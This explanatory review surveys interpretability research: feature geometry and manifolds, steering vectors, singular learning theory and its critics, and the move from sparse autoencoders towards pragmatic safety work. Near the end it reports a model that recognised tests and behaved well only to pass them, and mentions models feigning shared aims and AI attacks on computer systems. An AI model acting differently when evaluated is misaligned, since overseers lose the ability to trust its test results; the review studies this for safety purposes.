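T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study, this time on models anyone can download, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters.

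| Model | Correct line breaks | Variation in count explained by a linear probe | Share of the curve's variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 86.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85.2% | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72.4% | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 74.4% | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (family) | 49.1% | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (family) | 36.3% | 78.8% |

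The curve appears in most of these models and is least regular in GPT-2, which is also the worst at breaking lines. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Pythia-410m does far better than the larger GPT-2-XL. T-Tech suggests the training data matter more.

However, the probe's success doesn't closely match a model's skill at placing line breaks. Pythia-160m encodes the count slightly more clearly than Pythia-410m but places far fewer line breaks correctly, so a model may hold the count without using it well. T-Tech used a single line width, so characters used and characters remaining always add up to about 150, and its curves could represent either. The study reproduces the curve but not the mechanism, since it did not test the attention heads or intervene on the models, and it describes its probes as correlational.

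### Circles that come from the data

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a much simpler origin for some shapes. They recorded which of the 10,000 most common words appear in each short stretch of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress these 10,000 values into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct them. The network's directions for the twelve months form a circle, although its task doesn't involve calendars.

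The circle is already present in the text. January appears more often with December and February than with August. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and is strongest for neighbours, then the main patterns of variation are waves with a period of one year. Month j then sits at

(cos 30j°, sin 30j°),

which are points on a circle. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle by applying principal component analysis to the word records without any network. The ripples in Haiku's counting curve have a similar mathematical explanation, as Gurnee and colleagues show, because they appear whenever one squeezes many points, each similar only to its neighbours, into a few dimensions.

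A network with few dimensions benefits from keeping the correlations between words, because related words help to reconstruct one another. For example, the other words in a passage improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the months moved to perpendicular directions and no longer formed a circle. A linear probe can read the months from the circle almost perfectly, so the circle is compatible with purely linear encoding.

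Other shapes exist because a network's computation depends on them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. The network learned a map of the cities, and a probe fitted to some of them explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of the others. Keeping only the two map directions lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them lowered it to 22.4%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give. A second network, trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, used circles in the same way.

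Haiku's counting curve belongs with the map, because changing the position on the curve changes the output. But whether a model uses a shape is a separate question from where the shape came from, and a picture of the shape isn't enough to settle either one. Yao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models compute with their circles of days and months, and those circles could still have come from word correlations.

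### Categories made of nonsense

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the linear hypothesis to categories such as animals. They studied the vectors that Google's Gemma-2B uses to score each possible next word, after rescaling the space so that these vectors spread equally in every direction. They reported that related categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, form the corners of a polytope. They also found a right angle between a general concept and the step to a narrower one:

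animal · (mammal − animal) = 0.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* ran the same code on five meaningless categories, each a long list of unrelated things, and these categories also formed polytopes and right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* replaced the trained word vectors with random ones, and both patterns appeared again.

The polytopes are easier to explain. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Points almost never line up this way in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. Two random vectors in this space also meet at nearly a right angle, because the cosine between them is typically about 1/√n in n dimensions, or 0.02 here. The rescaling brings the words' vectors even closer to perpendicular.

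A made-up category shows how little meaning is required. Suppose that the vectors a, b and c for three words are perpendicular and have length 1. Someone declares that all three words are "bleggs" and that the first is also a "lant". If the vector for a category is the average of its members, then

blegg · lant = (a + b + c)/3 · a = 1/3, and blegg · blegg = 3/9 = 1/3.

So blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, and the right angle follows simply from counting every lant as a blegg.

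A co-author of the original paper replied under the post that a plot in which joy and sadness looked perpendicular never included an estimate for joy, and that the cosine between them is 0.22. The co-author also accepted that the first version of the paper lacked good controls, and described new ones. When the team paired each narrow concept with a random general one, the right angles disappeared. This is weak evidence, as Lee and colleagues explain, because if mammal and the random vector r are nearly perpendicular, then r · (mammal − r) is about −r · r, which cannot be zero, so r and mammal − r cannot be perpendicular.

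Another control is more convincing. The team estimated the vectors for the narrow and general concepts from separate sets of words, so that overlap between the lists could no longer create a right angle. The right angles then disappeared for shuffled word vectors but remained for the real ones. This suggests that the words for mammals share a component with the words for other animals, in about the amount the theory requires. The result therefore supports a narrower version of the claim about hierarchies. The polytopes still show nothing specific to language, although a reader who tried random words found that they formed smaller polytopes than the words for animals did.

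### How much of a model is curved?

Even where curves are real, they may account for little of what a model represents. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, found a way to separate the straight parts of an activation from the curved ones. If a feature is a straight ray from the origin, strengthening it moves the activation in the direction it already points. If a feature is a circle around the origin, changing it moves the activation perpendicular to that direction. Keeping only the part of the activation that lies along the directions in which it can move therefore preserves rays and removes circles.

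They tested the method on a small network that both added numbers on a 53-hour clock and copied a separate list of inputs. Keeping only the straight part preserved the copying almost perfectly but left the addition no better than guessing. Keeping only the rest had the opposite effect. In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the interpretable information was in the straight part, except on tasks already known to involve curves. The tool they used to read that information is linear, which may favour straight features.

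### Steering along a curve

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, usually by adding a fixed vector. If the activations lie on a curve, adding a fixed vector may move them off it. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues tested this in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) by giving Llama-3.2 lists of random numbers. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one have nearly the same mean and spread as the list. For lists with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the activations form a curve.

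The team tried to move the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500. Going halfway along the straight line from the activations for 300 to those for 700 brought the mean to 500 but made the predictions far too spread out. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. The team shows this difference in graphs but doesn't give a single number for it. A related method that follows the curve of the probes worked only between about 300 and 500.

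The comparison gives the curve an advantage, because drawing it requires examples of activations for the means in between. Someone who has examples for 500 could move from 300 to 500 by adding the difference between the average activations for the two. This step is also straight, but it ends on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues changed Haiku's character count in much the same way. Following the curve should matter most when no examples of the target exist but the curve's shape is known from nearby values. Sarfati and colleagues also point out that they studied only numbers, and that continuous quantities are harder to find in ordinary language.

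Geometry can also help predict when steering will fail. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about behaviour and personality. For each set, the steering vector was the average difference between activations for answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't. Steering was more reliable when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

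The link with direction arises because one vector cannot represent a group of differences well when they point in very different directions. Suppose that all the differences have length 1 and that the average cosine between two of them is 0.25. Their average then has a length of only √0.25 = 0.5, and a typical difference is about 60 degrees away from it. Braun concludes that steering fails where a behaviour does not correspond to a straight direction. But the differences could also disagree because the examples are noisy or mix several behaviours, with no curve involved. The diagnosis is useful whatever the cause, and calculating it takes only averages and cosines.

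### One study and a wider programme

The seven signs give different results for the line-breaking study and for geometric interpretability as a whole.

| Sign | Line-breaking study | Geometric interpretability in general |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of assumptions | Good: the count is a known quantity with a natural order | Unknown for most concepts, which have no obvious coordinates |
| Necessity of the theorem | Partly: rotations explain the comparison, using elementary algebra | Often no: word correlations are enough for the circle of months |
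| Novel prediction | Partly: the extra heads, but no number in advance | Few, and mostly without numbers |
| Null comparison | Passed: random directions, a random head, 180 character pairs | Failed for polytopes, passed in part for hierarchies |
| Simpler rival | Better than one direction, and shorter than a list of ten features | Directions seem to carry most of the readable information |
| Measurability at scale | Yes, in a commercial model, but with much work by hand | Easy for a curve that one suspects, hard for one that nobody suspects |
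| Stated limits | Yes: a long list of open questions | Mixed: the weak linear hypothesis rules nothing out |

Researchers could run a sharper test of the line-breaking account. "Aluminum" needs ten characters, including its space and a full stop, so in a 50-character line the line break should disappear when researchers lower the model's count from 42 to about 40. The change should be gradual because the probes' estimates of the count are typically off by about five characters, and researchers could calculate how steep it should be before running the experiment.

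Gurnee and colleagues treat the curve and the ten features as two descriptions of the same thing. They prefer the curve when they have it, because the features break the computation into many small interactions. But they found the features first. They had started with probes and made little progress because they did not know that the model kept the line width separate from the count, or that it stored the width only at line breaks. They call the result "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and ask for methods that find such curves automatically.

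Without such methods, researchers can study a curve only if they already know what varies along it. They can label a text with its character counts and then look for the matching curve, but they have no comparable scale for honesty or an intention to deceive. They would not know how to order the examples, or whether a curve they found was the right one.

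## Can singular learning theory connect the geometry of the loss to what a network has learned?

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s, is a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how simple a solution is by how much of the surrounding parameter space gives nearly as good a solution. Timaeus, a research organisation, has used the coefficient to divide the training of small language models into stages. The theorems are sound, but critics doubt that they explain these experiments, or why networks do well on new data.

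### Why the usual statistics fails

Most statistical formulas assume a regular model. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) lists two conditions for regularity: different parameter settings must give different predictions, and every small change in the parameters must have a measurable effect.

Neural networks break both conditions. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halving its output weights leaves the network's output unchanged. If a unit never switches on, its output weights can take any value without affecting the output. The lowest points of the loss therefore form flat valleys instead of isolated pits, and the valleys may cross. Researchers call such minima degenerate.

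A tiny network that computes w₁w₂x shows the problem. If the right answer is always 0, the network makes no errors when either weight is 0. Its excess loss K, the amount by which its loss exceeds the best possible, is proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero along two lines that cross at the origin. The crossing point is a singularity, and no bowl-shaped approximation fits the loss there.

### The learning coefficient

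Lau and colleagues explain the coefficient by measuring the volume of weight settings whose excess loss is below some small tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

ε^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that are twice as good.

For K = w₁² + w₂², the good settings fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. For K = w₁²w₂², they fill a thin cross along the two axes. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area of the cross is

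4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The exponent of ε is now 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and the logarithm is a smaller correction. Reducing ε from 0.0001 to 0.000001 shrinks the area of the disc a hundredfold but that of the cross only about sevenfold.

Watanabe's main result concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it after each example. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight of evidence for the settings in it, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. After n examples it is about

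nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss at the region's best point. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2. In a singular model it can be much smaller, and it can differ from one solution to another.

More data favours the simpler of two regions only when they are equally accurate. If they have the same loss and their coefficients differ by ½, the odds in favour of the simpler one grow roughly as √n, reaching about 1,000 to one after a million examples. But suppose the more complex region has a loss 0.01 lower and a coefficient 10 higher. The free energies are then equal when 0.01n = 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples. The simpler region is more probable up to that point, but another thousand examples move the odds from even to more than 7,000 to one in favour of the more accurate region.

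### Estimating it for a real network

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead start from the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step combines the gradient of the loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate of λ near that point, called the local learning coefficient, is

nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

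with β = 1/log n. If many nearby settings are almost as good, the average loss hardly rises and the estimate is low.

The formula gives the right answer in simple cases. If K = w², the walk settles into a bell curve in which the average of w² is 1/(2nβ), so this direction contributes ½ to λ. A steeper quadratic gives a narrower bell curve but still contributes ½, so λ does not measure curvature. A direction in which K = w⁴ contributes ¼, and a flat direction contributes 0.

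Lau and colleagues also tested the method on deep linear networks, which have layers but no nonlinear units. Mathematicians can calculate the true coefficient for these networks, and the estimates matched it for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The true value is unknown for the image classifier ResNet18, so they could only compare versions trained in different ways. Larger training steps, smaller batches of examples and more momentum (carrying over part of each step into the next) all gave lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images. The training loss could not show this difference because it fell to zero in most of the runs.

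### What the experiments detected

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They marked a new stage wherever the coefficient levelled off. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences and begun to use the position of each token. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues a sequence seen earlier in the text. With this circuit, a model can complete an unusual surname after it has appeared once. The team found no comparable change in the fifth stage. The first four stages appeared again in all five runs with different random starts.

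They compared the coefficient with simpler measures on a second model, which had about 50,000 parameters and learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Standard curvature measures revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages, but two of the four were clearly visible in the ordinary loss curve.

The team looked for changes after drawing the boundaries between stages, and some measure of skill or structure would probably have changed during almost any stretch of early training. The language model's induction circuit is better evidence, because other researchers had already described it and its parts appeared in the expected order.

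*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes a more recent method for measuring how each part of a network responds to a change in the data. Researchers calculate how the average rise in loss from disturbing a single attention head would change if one kind of text were slightly more common. They call this change a susceptibility. When they repeated the calculation for many texts and heads, one of the main patterns in the results separated the heads in the induction circuit from the others.

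*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 interpretable clusters, 50.8% of which matched features from sparse autoencoders. The clusters remained coherent when the researchers measured them with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Agreement between two different methods is encouraging, but it does not show whether the unmatched clusters are features that sparse autoencoders miss or patterns the network does not use.

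Turing machines, simple idealised computers, offer a cleaner test because anyone can read their instructions. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) uses susceptibilities to look for a machine's internal structure in the loss around it. *Patterning* (2026) works in the opposite direction, looking for changes to the training data that would give a network a chosen structure or a different learning coefficient.

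### How different is this from catastrophe theory?

Catastrophe theory and singular learning theory both study functions near points where a bowl-shaped approximation fails, and connect such points with sudden change. Hoogland and colleagues cite René Thom's 1972 book and the recent landscape models of embryo cells among their motivations. But Thom's theorem classifies shapes, while Watanabe's gives each shape a number that researchers can try to measure.

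This difference is smaller than it seems, because catastrophe theory also gives numbers in optics, such as the exponent of ¼ for light at a cusp. The learning coefficient of w⁴ is ¼ for much the same reason, with the number of examples replacing the inverse wavelength. But a physicist can derive the exponent from the theorem and check it against measurements of the light, whereas nobody can calculate λ for a language model in advance, so an estimate of it does not test the theory.

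The learning coefficient λ also leaves out most of a singularity's shape. The functions w₁²w₂⁴ and (w₁² + w₂²)⁴ both have λ = ¼ at the origin, although the first is zero along two crossing lines and the second only at a single point. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves a related result for networks with polynomial units. The set of functions such a network can compute may have cusps and places where separate branches meet. The cusps lower the coefficient, but a meeting of well-behaved branches leaves it unchanged. Knowing only λ therefore tells us less about a singularity than knowing its place on Thom's list.

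A Bayesian learner and a network in training also change suddenly in different ways. The Bayesian learner switches as soon as another region becomes more probable. The network moves step by step, like Thom's ball, and can stay near one solution long after a better one exists. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory with Timaeus, distinguishes these two kinds of transition and accepts that the link between them is not obvious. Hoogland and colleagues cite an experiment on small autoencoders that found both kinds, each with sudden jumps in the estimated coefficient.

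### Does it explain why networks generalise?

A network can have enough parameters to memorise random labels and still do well on new examples. According to Hoogland, a Bayesian learner's extra error on new examples is about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. For a regular model with a million parameters, λ is 500,000, so with 100,000 training examples the extra error would be about 5, which is very high. If λ were only 1,000, the extra error would be about 0.01.

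Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, objects that the theory gives no reason to expect simple functions to have low coefficients. A model that computes (1 − w²)x², with a single parameter w, illustrates the problem. At w = 0 it gives x², and since K is proportional to w⁴ there, λ = ¼. At w = 1 it gives zero everywhere, and λ = ½. By this measure, x² is simpler than the zero function. To explain generalisation, the theory therefore needs the further assumption that real networks give low coefficients to simple functions. Skalse thinks this assumption is probably true, but that it would then provide the whole explanation.

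Murfet replied that λ measures the cost of representing a function in a particular model and was never meant to measure the function's simplicity in general. He thereby answers the charge of inconsistency but concedes that the theory does not explain why networks suit real data. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that Skalse's post could begin by comparing what people want from the theory with what it currently provides. Readers would then be less surprised that the theory addresses a different question.

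Skalse prefers another explanation, that random weights are exponentially more likely to give simple functions than complex ones, but it has a similar gap. A comment under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* points out that the underlying theorem gives only an upper bound on the probability of complex functions, and that this bound also holds for polynomial models that generalise badly. Skalse also objects that singular learning theory describes the limit of infinite data, where any reasonable model generalises. This objection is stronger because the puzzle is why networks generalise from limited data.

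### Are the experiments about singularities at all?

Dmitry Vaintrob, who also criticized work on linear regions, accepts the theorem and likes the experiments but denies that the theorem explains the experimental results. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that the number of examples needed for the formula to become accurate may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. He also points out that almost any small disturbance removes an exact singularity. Thom made the same observation about potentials and built his classification around the forms that survive such disturbances. Some degeneracies in networks also survive, such as the freedom to rescale a ReLU unit, but Vaintrob thinks their effect is small compared with what people measure.

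Suppose K = w⁴ + 0.001w². Very close to w = 0, the second term dominates, so the true coefficient is ½. But as long as nβ is well below a million, the random walk mostly stays where w⁴ is larger, and the estimate is about ¼. The estimate correctly describes how much freedom the weight has at that scale, but Watanabe's theorem uses the true coefficient.

One of Vaintrob's two examples from machine learning is a network that learns to add numbers on a clock. A theory that treats each unit's weights as a random draw from a shared distribution predicts the network's free energy, and experiments confirm the prediction. The leading term is an integral that need not be a rational number, while a learning coefficient always is. The other example is approximating a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory works here if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure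 its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks the singular values fall off gradually, roughly as i^(−0.4) for the i-th value, so the thousandth is still 6% of the first and there is no clear gap between values that count as zero and the rest.

He would therefore call the work of Timaeus a "thermodynamic interpretation" of learning. Thermodynamics describes systems with many parts through averages such as temperature, and the estimated coefficient corresponds to heat capacity, the energy needed to warm something by one degree. The agreement in deep linear networks does not refute his argument, because the theory's conditions hold exactly there. Under his argument, the induction circuit and the 510 clusters remain valid findings, but they no longer count as evidence for the theory of singularities.

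### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss, so it never calculates the probabilities in Watanabe's theorem. Hoogland treats Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training and relies on experiments to show where its predictions hold. Skalse, otherwise a critic, considers this model reasonable because the two processes tend to find similar functions. As supporting evidence, Louis (2024) describes an error bound that had been proved only for exact Bayesian learning but gave fairly tight predictions for ordinary image classifiers and reproduced the rise in error as more labels were randomised.

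This evidence concerns the end of training, whereas the division into stages depends on the path training takes. The coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in mid-training is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still found the estimates stable, and they call the reason an open problem. The usual account, in which a Bayesian learner moves to more complex solutions, also doesn't explain why the coefficient fell during the third stage of the language model's training.

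### Steam engines and AI safety

Hoogland's case for theory starts with a steamboat whose boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817, killing ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended wrought iron in place of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Engineers had improved the engines by trial and error, and a real understanding of heat came decades later. Hoogland compares the committee's remedies to interpretable designs, guardrails and tests for dangerous abilities, and argues that AI will also need a theory like thermodynamics. The talk even lists catastrophe theory among the sciences that explained when machines suddenly break.

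The worry is that two networks can behave identically in training and differently afterwards, for instance if one is only pretending to share its makers' aims. Hoogland hopes to tell them apart by the geometry of the loss around each one. The steam engine story is a good argument for studying theory, but it doesn't favour this theory over others. It also supports practical measures, since engineers could fit safety valves long before anyone understood thermodynamics.

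### The seven signs

Watanabe built the theory for models whose parameters are not uniquely determined, so in this respect its assumptions fit networks better than those of classical statistics do. But its theorems do not allow the kinks in ReLU units, although smooth functions can approximate these units. The theorems also assume Bayesian learning in the limit of infinite data, whereas real training is not Bayesian and uses finite data.

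Statisticians need the theorem for models in which the standard approximation fails. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) derives exact coefficients for one widely used family of such models. Lau and colleagues also list applications of a related criterion for choosing between models, including a study of how unevenly COVID-19 spreads. Interpretability researchers could disturb the weights and record the loss without knowing any algebraic geometry, although the idea of what to measure came from the theorem.

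The agreement in deep linear networks is a successful numerical prediction, but there is no comparable one for language models. A good test would use a task with two known solutions. Researchers could calculate the loss and learning coefficient of each solution, then predict how much data it would take for a network to switch from one to the other.

Five repeated runs show that the stages are reproducible, but they don't provide a null comparison. For that, the team could place the stage boundaries at random training steps and count how often a skill or circuit seems to emerge between them.

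The coefficient did better than curvature, a simpler measure, and in the language model it revealed boundaries that the loss did not show clearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, also credits it with distinguishing models that have the same training loss.

Estimating the coefficient throughout the training of the 3-million-parameter model took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. The time seems to grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same procedure would take about 200,000 hours for a model with 3 billion. The team later cut the time to about two hours per run by taking fewer samples, though on a different type of chip. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that nothing guarantees that the sampling has converged, and that tuning it takes a lot of computation when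 the true value is unknown.

Hoogland and colleagues present their two models as case studies and acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect. They later replaced "Drives" in their title with "and". In a talk, Hoogland is much bolder, and looks forward to designing AI systems with chosen values and abilities, as materials scientists design substances with chosen properties.

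## How is interpretability choosing among its frameworks?

Interpretability researchers have already adopted and partly abandoned one framework from outside the field. Superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units, led them to build sparse autoencoders. These spread quickly from 2023 but had done poorly in several practical tests by 2025. Large teams have since changed direction, and researchers disagree about whether to choose the next approach by its usefulness, by stricter statistics, or by its promise as a physics-like theory.

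### From compressed sensing to sparse autoencoders

Superposition draws on compressed sensing, a method that mathematicians developed in the mid-2000s and that hospitals now use to shorten MRI scans. The method recovers a long list of numbers from far fewer weighted sums, provided most of the numbers are zero. If at most k of m numbers are nonzero, a few times k log(m/k) sums are enough. A list of a million numbers with 100 nonzero needs a few thousand sums.

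A network could save space in the same way. Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart, each of length 1. To read a feature, the next layer takes the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with zero. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both come out at half their true strength. But if each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, two or more appear together in only about 3 inputs in 10,000. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are rare, as *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* explains.

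The trouble for researchers is that neither unit stands for a single feature. According to the primer, they can either design networks that discourage superposition or extract the features from ordinary networks afterwards. Anthropic tried both. Its *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a 2022 paper on an activation function that made more neurons (the usual name for units in this work) understandable, but extraction with sparse autoencoders became far more popular.

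A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a sum of dictionary directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on that are never negative. In the basic version, training minimises

|x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + c(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term measures the error. The second is a penalty, also used in compressed sensing, that favours using few directions. For example, the activation (1, 1) can be written as a step of length 1 along each axis, with a total penalty of 2c, or as a single diagonal step of length 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41c. The lower penalty for the diagonal helps if the network really has a diagonal feature. But if the network has only two features that often occur together, the autoencoder can lower its penalty by learning a third feature that the network doesn't have.

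In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* used the method to split 512 neurons of a small one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. The neurons themselves seemed hopeless to interpret at the time. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 on the paper's scale from 0 to 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Sparse autoencoders were also easy to work on, since anyone with an open model could train a new variant and score it on reconstruction error and sparsity.

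### What the tests found

An autoencoder can score well on error and still make the model much worse. One test is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. Bushnaq (2024) reported in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this usually made a language model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. The damage was hard to see in the usual score, which compares the reconstruction with setting the whole layer to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the autoencoder and 10 with the layer at zero. The autoencoder then "recovers" 97.5% of the loss. But on the Chinchilla scaling curve, where the loss above a floor of about 1.69 shrinks as compute^(−0.154), reaching a loss of 2.2 takes about 25 times less compute than reaching 2.0. Leo Gao agreed in a reply to Bushnaq that the usual score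 gives misleadingly large numbers.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later regretted how it had measured progress. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they learned little from improving the trade-off between error and sparsity, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. They learned more from testing their prediction that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary linear probe, since it would rely on meaningful properties instead of accidents of the training examples. In March 2025 the team reported that linear probes were in fact better at spotting harmful requests. Attempts to use autoencoders to make models forget chosen knowledge also went badly. The team still finds sparse autoencoders useful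 for discovering things in a model that nobody was looking for.

The results were worse in the null comparison, which used language models with random weights. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025), whom Méloux and colleagues cite, found apparently interpretable features in these models too. Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so a feature that responds to "Tuesday" may show only that the text contains that word.

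### Did researchers misread the evidence for superposition?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire published an essay arguing that superposition was the wrong diagnosis from the start. He had helped find the original evidence in 2019, when he and Chris Olah studied a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the kind needed as evidence.

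Many neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had also seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in architecture but the same size and data, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. His second experiment, training versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, is more informative because superposition suggests that a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Instead, the neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

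For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary, and the numbers depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these jobs unrelated, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

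*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplied the technical evidence by studying a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the active expert neurons raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages that activate a neuron from random text. This is an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, simulating a switched-off neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

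Part of the disagreement comes from judging neurons by what activates them instead of by what they do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts, but in both cases its output makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

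A sceptical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested whether the sparsity holds in other models by measuring how many neurons each of 23 models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. Explaining a single prediction could therefore become harder as models grow, even if every neuron has a clear function. These results do not test the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately.

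testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. Explanations that work on ordinary text might fail on gibberish, on malicious prompts or on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. These are also the cases where people most need an explanation.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, some overlap is unavoidable. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in all, and every neuron adds its output to a shared list of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular in that space, so most neurons' outputs must overlap with others. The essay's evidence is about whether single neurons mix unrelated jobs, so much about overlapping directions would still need a mathematical explanation.

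### Choosing by usefulness

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would work directly on safety problems. Its main example came from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

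The team now ties its work to proxy tasks, measurable tasks that should show progress towards a larger goal. It recommends starting with the simplest method available. It claims that the field's practical successes so far came from a very incomplete understanding of models, but not that full reverse-engineering is impossible.

Anthropic announced a similar shift on December 3, 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to break models down into components and explain how the components work together, but it now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives two urgent reasons for the change, the decline in written reasoning, which OpenAI has also reported for GPT-6 Astra, and a growing number of incidents, including attacks by AI models on real computer systems, in which investigators need to know why a model acted as it did. Explaining the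 mechanisms completely has also proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better.

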